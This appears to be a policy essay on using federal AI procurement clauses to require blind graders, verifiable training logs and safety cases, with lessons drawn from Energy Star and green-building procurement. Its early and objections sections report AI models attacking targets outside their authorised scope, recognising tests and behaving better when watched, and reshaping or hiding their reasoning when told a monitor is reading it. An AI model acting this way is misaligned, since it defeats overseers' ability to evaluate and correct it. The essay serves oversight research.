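GSA's clause already lets agencies test the models they buy, and tests are very good at finding common misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks to see whether it would attack targets outside its authorised scope. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra completed a simulated attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

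The sampling arithmetic for grader inputs applies here too:

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 29.2% (Astra's rate) | 9 |
| 6.3% (GPT-5.6 Sol's rate) | 47 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |

An agency that ran 300 tests without seeing the behaviour would know only that it probably occurs in less than 1% of such cases. If its staff then sent the model a million requests a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean 100 incidents a day.

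A large agency can afford thirty thousand runs, but someone also has to recognise the behaviour in the transcripts. If the behaviour occurs in 1 in 10,000 runs, about three transcripts would contain it. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 300 others, and one that caught only half the real cases would double the number of runs needed.

This assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary work. If the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises a share *r* of tests, the observed rate falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *r*). Developers have begun to measure this evaluation awareness. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control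 Risk*. If the model had behaved well in all of those cases as a result, the agency would need about 42,000 runs instead of 30,000. With 99% recognition it would need 3 million, and with perfect recognition no number would be enough.

The 29% figure doesn't show that Mythos Preview deceived anyone, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently. But the average may also understate the problem, because a scheming model would have most reason to be careful in the scenarios built to tempt it, and those may be the easiest to recognise as tests.

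OpenAI has studied a broader habit it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it has been given. OpenAI saw metagaming increase across alignment tests, capability tests and games, and cautions that this reasoning may not stay visible in the chain of thought. A tester who searches the chain of thought for phrases such as "this looks like a test" could then find fewer of them even as the model got better at spotting tests.

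In its training guidelines, OpenAI also suggests tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress. An agency could write a similar threshold into a contract as an output condition. The agency would have to measure recognition using more than the model's own words, or the developer might meet the threshold with a model that still recognises tests but no longer mentions it.

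It is also very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). For example, Astra's out-of-scope attacks fell substantially when the researchers told it that anything not specifically listed was out of scope. A failed test is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong, but even many passes can't establish that a model does not scheme.

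### Proving how a developer trained a model

Logs are only as trustworthy as the people who keep them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to prove that a particular training process produced a particular set of weights. In one approach, a verifier repeats randomly chosen pieces of the run. For blind graders it would work like this:

1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals. With each copy it stores what led to the next one: the model's attempts, the text sent to the graders, their scores, and the random numbers the software used.
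2. The developer immediately gives the verifier a hash of each package. A hash is a short code computed from a file. It doesn't reveal the contents, but changing even one character of the file would produce a different code.
3. After the run, the verifier picks some intervals at random. The developer opens those packages on a secure machine on its own premises.
4. The verifier checks that the packages match their hashes. It then runs the recorded grader on the recorded inputs to see whether the scores come out the same, and repeats the adjustment of the weights.
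5. If the result matches the next saved copy, those scores probably did produce that stretch of training. If the grader's inputs also contained no reasoning, the grader was blind during that stretch.
6. The verifier compares the hash of the last copy with the model that the agency receives.

If a developer had falsified 1% of the intervals, checking 300 intervals would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified interval. In a run with 10,000 intervals, repeating 300 would take roughly 3% of the original computing power. That is a small amount for a check this strong, but it might still cost millions of dollars for a frontier model.

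Comparing the weights is difficult because a repeated stretch of training rarely produces an exact match. Chips working in parallel add numbers in slightly varying order, so the rounding errors differ each time. The verifier has to accept small differences, and a skilled cheat can try to hide within them. Reinforcement learning makes matching harder, because a tiny numerical difference can change one word of the model's attempt at a task and then everything after it. An attempt that used a live website may be impossible to repeat. The verifier can avoid some of these problems by accepting the recorded attempts and rechecking only the scores and the weight adjustments, but then it has to trust that the model produced those attempts.

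A zero-knowledge proof, another cryptographic approach, shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data. It would suit companies that guard their training methods, but producing the proof takes far more computing power than the training itself. In 2025 these techniques worked on models far smaller than commercial ones. By late 2026 no developer appears to have published a proof of either kind for a frontier reinforcement learning run, so a contract that required one would exclude every bidder. An agency could already ask developers to save the hashes, which costs very little and would make later checks possible.

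### Objections

Developers worry most about their trade secrets, with some reason, since the design of graders and rewards is among the most valuable things a frontier company knows. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what resident evaluators could publish, although both had said in September that evaluators should have editorial independence. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. A person familiar with earlier evaluations told Reuters that the information that companies regard as crucial property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

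The overlap is smaller for a narrow clause than for a general safety review. An assessor checking for blind graders has to see the reward code but needs to report only a number. Anthropic published its 8% figure without revealing how its rewards work. Judging whether an exposure did any harm is harder because it depends partly on how much reinforcement learning the developer used, an amount companies keep secret. An agency could let the assessor see that amount without reporting it.

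Reuters mentions that one protection under discussion is to have company employees observe the evaluators as they work. That might be acceptable while an assessor reads code, but it would defeat the point of private interviews.

Agencies also lack people who can do this work, though the federal government as a whole has more expertise than a typical contracting office. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and found two new security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI combined them with another technique into an attack that succeeded about half the time and could have let an intruder take over a user's session. Testing a product differs from auditing training logs, but this example shows that federal experts can find things a developer has missed. A clause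 could assign the audit to CAISI, or to an assessor it approves, so that no agency would have to build its own team.

A harder objection is that the government would commit to a method before anyone has shown that it works, or for how long. The value of blind graders depends on the chain of thought remaining a useful record. In March 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 Thinking could reshape its reasoning on instruction only 0.3% of the time when that reasoning was 10,000 characters long. OpenAI considered such low scores encouraging, because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily disguise it.

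By September, however, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, as Financial Express reports. Two earlier models did so far less often, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. The March figure isn't directly comparable because it is for longer reasoning, which models control less well. Astra also sometimes wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was reading it, and some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

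A clause on graders would not obviously prevent any of this. OpenAI warns that tests could overestimate how safe agents are if the agents can deliberately reshape their reasoning when they know someone is monitoring it. The company is now investigating alternatives that examine a model's internal activity. An agency could respond by making the clause expire after a year or two unless officials renew it, and by letting the developer propose a replacement practice with evidence that it works at least as well. This only partly answers the objection, because in the meantime the agency may pay for a practice that no longer matters.

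A developer can also follow the clause's wording but not its purpose. It could hide the model's reasoning from every grader and still train the model on thousands of examples of tidy, innocent-looking reasoning, or it could encourage the model to do more of its thinking in the final answer, which graders are allowed to see. The second may already happen unintentionally. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and final answers, so scoring the answers also shapes the reasoning. He thinks this has had more effect than the accidental exposures. A longer list of forbidden acts would prevent some of these workarounds but could never cover them all.

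### Naming a method or demanding a safety case

An agency could require the developer to argue that the model is safe enough for the job, instead of specifying a method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have used them for years, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

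Suppose an agency wants an AI agent to correct errors in benefit records. The developer's main claim might be that the agent is very unlikely to make unauthorised changes and hide them. It could support this by claiming that training did not reward concealment and that a monitor would catch the agent if it tried anyway. As evidence for the first supporting claim, it might present the exposure rate of its graders and the results of Apollo's review. For the second, it might present tests in which people deliberately made the agent misbehave to see whether the monitor detected it. A reader can then see which evidence supports each claim and where the argument would fail.

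OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家. In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. An agency buying from OpenAI could therefore ask for a version of a document that the company already produces.

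A safety case deals much better with developers that comply only in form. A developer that kept its graders blind but trained on tidied reasoning would still have to explain why the reasoning was reliable. A safety case also lets a developer use a different method if it can defend the choice, which matters while researchers disagree.

A safety case is harder to enforce in a contract than a specific prohibition. One log entry is enough to prove a breach of a clause that forbids graders to see the model's reasoning. But when a clause requires a convincing argument, someone has to judge whether it is convincing, and the agency's staff may be unable to. An official who doesn't know which question to ask could accept a long document full of diagrams as sufficient. The only clear breaches would be failing to submit the document or including a false statement in it.

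A combination would probably work better than either alone:

> The developer shall give the agency a safety case for the delivered model. In the safety case, the developer shall state the share of grader inputs that contained any part of a chain of thought. If the share is above zero, the developer shall also explain why the model's reasoning is still reliable enough for the agency's monitor. The independent assessor shall verify the share and decide whether the explanation is adequate.

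Under this clause, the developer would have to give one fact that an assessor can check and reasons that an expert can dispute. The clause would not require graders to be blind to the model's reasoning. A developer whose graders saw the reasoning in 8% of episodes could still win the contract if it persuaded someone who had read the logs that its reasons were sound.

### The White House accord and purchasing rules

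Six companies have already accepted outside review in principle. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They voluntarily pledged to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, NPR reports. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

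GSA issued its AI clause the day before the companies signed the accord, and the budget office's AI memos are older, so none of these documents could have referred to the accord. A later rule or a single solicitation could, for example by requiring a bidder that signed the accord to name its outside evaluator, state what that evaluator was allowed to examine, and give the agency the resulting report. The signatories could hardly object that outside evaluation was new to them. A contracting officer might also cite the accord as a sign that such reviews are becoming customary in the industry, which would help justify the requirement under the rule that limits unusual terms in commercial purchases.

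Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi. If the body published a standard on graders, an agency could cite it in a contract, much as OMB relied on NIST's framework for secure software. Unlike NIST, which is a public agency, the developers would be writing a standard for their own training.

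## How buyers' standards spread to the private market

Even a clause that an agency can check covers only the models that the agency buys. A purchasing standard can still reach everyone else's products in four main ways:

- A manufacturer finds one product line cheaper to run than two, so it builds everything to the government's specification.
- A label or public list tells private customers what to ask for.
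- Suppliers learn how to meet the standard, and more of them offer to do it.
- Other buyers copy the government's text because that is easier than writing their own.

Energy Star, the American label for energy-efficient products, has relied on all four.

### The label and the computer order

Around 1990 many office workers left their computers running when they weren't using them, partly because they believed switching a machine off shortened its life. Manufacturers could have built desktop computers that went to sleep when idle, but they mostly didn't because they saw no demand, according to Energy Star's *Product Retrospective* (2012). A specialist at one large manufacturer recalled that the marketing department had told the designers not to bother.

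The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced the Energy Star label in 1992. To earn it, a computer or monitor had to drop to 30 watts or less after a period of inactivity, about 70% below normal use. On 21 April 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy qualifying equipment, partly on the grounds that the government was the world's largest buyer of computer equipment (*Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment*, Federal Register, 1993). The order applied to all federal purchases of personal computers, monitors and associated printers after 18 October, according to *Specifying energy efficiency to stimulate the market*. By the end of 1994 all the major manufacturers had joined the program, and buyers could choose from more than 2,000 qualifying models.

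In *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power*, Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues give most of the credit to the order. They write that manufacturers paid little attention to the label at first, then joined "almost overnight" because they wanted to keep their federal sales and expected private buyers to follow. Some of them worked for the federal energy programme, so they weren't neutral, but the sequence of events supports their account.

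It is harder to say what would have happened without the order. The order came so soon after the label that nobody could see how the label would do alone, and there was no similar market without a federal buyer for comparison. The standard was also unusually easy to accept. Laptops were already getting power-saving features, the main technical problems were nearly solved, and every customer would save on electricity. EPA's *Purchasing An Energy Star Computer* promised private buyers these savings "with no sacrifice in performance or cost". I suspect that federal buying made the change happen years sooner, but that sleep mode would have become normal eventually.

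A product can meet a standard without delivering the intended benefit. Later versions of the standard required manufacturers to ship computers with the power-saving features switched on, because those features save no energy if they are never used. An agency could similarly buy a model with readable reasoning but miss the benefit by never running a monitor on it.

### One watt on standby

President Bush tried the same approach in July 2001, after a demonstration of how much electricity household devices use when they are supposedly off. He ordered agencies to buy products that use no more than one watt on standby, or the lowest wattage available, where this was practical and cost-effective.

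The Energy Department first had to make the order usable. It held a workshop with industry and replaced a complicated definition of standby with a simple one, the lowest power a device draws while plugged in. It then narrowed 52 possible product types to 20 and built a public database where manufacturers could list their models. The database grew from 80 products in January 2002 to nearly 1,500 a year later. The department hoped that ranking products from lowest to highest standby power would make manufacturers compete.

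Low standby power typically cost a manufacturer up to a dollar per device and saved the owner about $10 over the device's life. Harris and colleagues projected that after five years federal agencies would save 230 gigawatt-hours a year and American consumers nearly 4,000, so almost all of the expected benefit depended on the standard spreading to the private market.

It is unknown whether the order changed products sold on the private market. Payne, Cheung and Fisher (2014), in *Evolution of Energy Efficiency Programs Over Time*, believe that it led manufacturers to adjust their products. But the department had by then stopped collecting data on products without the Energy Star label, so it couldn't compare labeled products with the rest of the market. Manufacturers also faced other pressures, such as a Japanese agreement to reach one watt of standby power for many products by 2003. *Can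 We Really Achieve Low Standby Power?*, an article in the trade magazine Electronic Design, predicted that the order would have no effect on companies that didn't sell to the government.

The department had also assumed that federal buyers would obey the order once they knew which products qualified, and it had no budget to check whether they did. It later worked with GSA to mark qualifying products with an icon in the government's online shop and to warn officials who were about to buy something else. Where too few products met the one-watt limit at the start, the department relaxed it. Desktop computers were first allowed three watts, and their limit was down to one watt by 2014. A buyer of AI models could likewise begin with an exposure rate that most developers can meet and lower it over time.

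### A petrol-powered alarm clock

For its first 18 years, Energy Star largely relied on manufacturers to test their own products. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented four companies and 20 products to test the certification process. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that the programme certified 15 of the products, including a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. It approved a fictitious computer monitor within 30 minutes. It rejected two products, and the auditors withdrew the other three after getting no decision.

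Only four of the 20 products had needed outside verification. Officials replied that they also relied on tests of products already in shops and on companies reporting their competitors, neither of which GAO had examined.

Real businesses asked to buy products from two of the invented companies because those companies were on the government's list. A label can therefore spread through a market even if nobody has checked the claim behind it. If banks and hospitals relied on a federal list of models with blind graders, a false entry would mislead them as well as the agency that accepted it.

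EPA responded quickly, requiring outside certification of every product from 1 January 2011 (Vokes and Monahan, *Third-Party Certification of ENERGY STAR Products*, 2010). The new system had handled about 10,000 product submissions by May, according to GAO's *Energy Star* (2011). Certification bodies also had to retest at least 10% of certified basic models. The system was fairly simple to repair because a laboratory can take a refrigerator from a shop and measure its electricity use, but nobody can test an AI model's training history that way.

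### Why the label survived

In May 2025 EPA drafted plans to eliminate Energy Star. By then, more than 1,000 manufacturers, home builders, advocacy groups and local governments had signed a letter asking the administration to keep it, according to KIOS's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* (2026), and almost 90% of Americans recognised the logo. Congress gave the programme $33 million in a budget law that President Trump signed in early 2026. The appliance manufacturers' association said it was "very pleased", according to The Independent's *The consumer-friendly Energy Star program survived Trump. What about other efficiency efforts?*

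The Energy Department has since replaced EPA as the lead agency for Energy Star under a ten-year agreement, according to Mondaq's *DOE's Energy Star Takeover And Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift*. Freedman (2026) reports in *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* that the two agencies were finalising the transition plan in September 2026.

The software attestation requirement had no such support, and the budget office ended it with a two-page memo. Vendors saw the attestation as paperwork for one customer, whereas appliance makers use the Energy Star label to sell to everyone. A training standard would probably last longer if developers could advertise that they met it.

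### Green buildings in California

A study of city building rules has the good comparison group that Energy Star lacks. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, examined California cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard. About nine in ten of these rules specified LEED, a certificate from the nonprofit US Green Building Council. Builders earn points for features such as bike racks or efficient water use, and the total determines the certificate's level.

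The rules didn't apply to private developers, so any change in private building would be a spillover. Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 cities that adopted a rule with 180 that didn't, based on population and the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough sign of how much residents cared about the environment. They compared the number of private buildings registered for LEED between 2001 and 2008.

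| Group | Extra private LEED registrations per year of exposure to a rule | Increase over the average |
|---|---|---|
| Cities that adopted a rule | 2.1 | 30% |
| Neighbouring cities without one | 0.15 | 12% |

The result for neighbouring cities is more convincing than the result for the adopting cities, because a city government that favours green buildings might quietly speed up permits for private ones, but it can't do so in a neighbouring city. The neighbours' result also held up when Simcoe and Toffel followed the cities over time, whereas the result for the adopting cities stayed positive but lost statistical significance. Since cities chose whether to adopt a rule, matching can't remove every difference between adopters and non-adopters.

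The study also tested several explanations. The rules didn't have more effect in greener cities, as they should have if they worked by making people aware of LEED. They also didn't have more effect in small markets with little competition, as they should have if they worked by making existing suppliers cheaper.

Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock. Developers hesitated to build green because few local architects and contractors knew how, and those professionals hesitated to train without demand from developers. A city's own projects gave them a reason to train. The number of accredited professionals grew faster in both the adopting cities and neighbouring ones, though the result for the adopting cities was less certain. Increases in accredited professionals and private green buildings then reinforced each other.

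Evidence from Sweden is less encouraging. A 2015 study of public contracts for cleaning services, by the economist Sofia Lundberg and colleagues, found that environmental criteria had at best a weak effect on how suppliers behaved.

### What separates the cases

A cleaning company can use approved products for the town hall and whatever it likes for other customers, but an architect who has learned to design a certified building brings that knowledge to the next private client. A greener cleaning contract also gives a private office little visible benefit, whereas the owner of a certified building can display the certificate in the lobby. Other studies cited by Simcoe and Toffel found that certified buildings earn 3% to 5% more in rent.

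The American cases differ in similar ways:

| Standard | How private buyers could recognise it | What they gained | Evidence that it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep mode in computers | Label | Lower electricity bills | Fast adoption, but no comparison group |
| One-watt standby | Public database | About $10 per device | No data on the wider market |
| Green buildings | Public register and plaque | Higher rents | Matched comparison of cities |
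| Secure-software attestation | Hardly at all, since the repository was closed | Perhaps safer software | None published |

The size of the government's purchases also mattered. Federal agencies were the largest single buyer of computers in 1993, and governments paid for 26% of maintenance and repair construction, according to a figure Simcoe and Toffel cite. They warn against applying their result to markets where the government buys little, the product brings few direct benefits, or the standards are already mature.

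### Five tests for blind graders

An assessor with access to the training logs can measure the exposure rate and report it as a single percentage, which would work well on a label. A customer can't obtain this figure by testing the product, so the label would depend on the assessor having that access.

The government could make exposure rates visible by publishing a list, like the standby database, that ranks models by their verified rates. There are few frontier developers, so the list would be short and the models easy to compare. The agency would need the right to publish these rates, which developers may resist granting.

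The comparison with computers is weakest on how useful the standard is to private buyers. A bank that lets an AI agent move money between accounts, and monitors the agent's reasoning, would benefit if that reasoning were a faithful record of how the agent reached its decisions. A firm that uses the same model to write slogans would hardly notice the difference. Customers who receive only a summary of the reasoning can't monitor it properly themselves. Much of the benefit of a model that hides less also goes to people other than the customer, such as those whose systems an agent might attack, and few customers will pay for benefits to others.

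Once a developer has rebuilt its training software to hide a model's reasoning from graders, doing the same for the next model would probably take little extra work, though any loss of performance would recur with every model. A one-dollar power supply saved enough electricity to cover its price, but hiding reasoning from graders offers no comparable saving.

A practice is more likely to spread to the private market if it is expensive to confine to one customer. If blind graders are as cheap as they seem, a developer would have no reason to make a separate government version and would use them for everything. It would be more likely to limit a practice to the government version if that practice made the model slower or less capable. The practices most likely to spread this way are therefore the ones developers find easiest to accept.

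### Who might copy the clause

Government standards seem most likely to spread to companies that already have to justify their choice of suppliers. A bank's lawyers could copy a federal clause on graders into the bank's own contract and tell its regulator that the wording came from the government. A company that insures businesses against damage by AI agents could ask for the exposure rate on its application form and charge less if the rate is low. Neither company would need a deep understanding of reinforcement learning. A developer that had already paid for an assessor's report could send it to both.

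Other governments could also copy a federal condition. *Energy efficient purchasing by state and local government* describes how American states and cities have based their own purchasing rules on federal criteria and Energy Star. New York State adopted similar criteria by law and governor's order. The OneGov deals already let states and cities buy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on the federal terms, so a common condition would be easier to arrange for AI models than it was for office equipment.

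A federal clause might also break a deadlock like the one in California. Few people outside the developers can audit a large training run, and few will learn how while nobody pays for such audits. Private customers can hardly demand an audit that nobody is available to do. If agencies paid for the first ten audits, the auditors could then work for banks and insurers. This route seems the most promising to me because it depends less on the government's share of a developer's revenue. Even a small number of contracts could support a few dozen specialists.

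### Why it might stay in government contracts

All of this is still a prediction, since there is no federal clause on graders to copy. The government also has less leverage than it had in 1993. Manufacturers rushed to join Energy Star to protect a large share of their sales, whereas a frontier developer may have less than 1% of its sales at stake. Private customers may not adopt the government's standards, since most choose models by price, speed and ability.

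A weak version might spread more easily than a strong one. A bank that wants a quick answer for its regulator has little reason to pay for an assessor if a signed statement is enough. Simcoe and Toffel also point out that a sharp cutoff can discourage suppliers from going beyond it. If a clause allowed graders to see the reasoning in up to 1% of episodes, a developer that had been aiming for zero might settle for 1%.

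They also warn that public buying can lock a market into the wrong standard, particularly one that companies designed to head off stricter regulation. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create could put agencies in that position. Even a well-chosen standard can become outdated. A federal clause on graders could expire after two years if models learned to disguise their reasoning anyway. The copies in private contracts and insurance forms would have no common expiry date, and developers might go on paying assessors to verify a practice that no longer revealed whether a model was hiding something.
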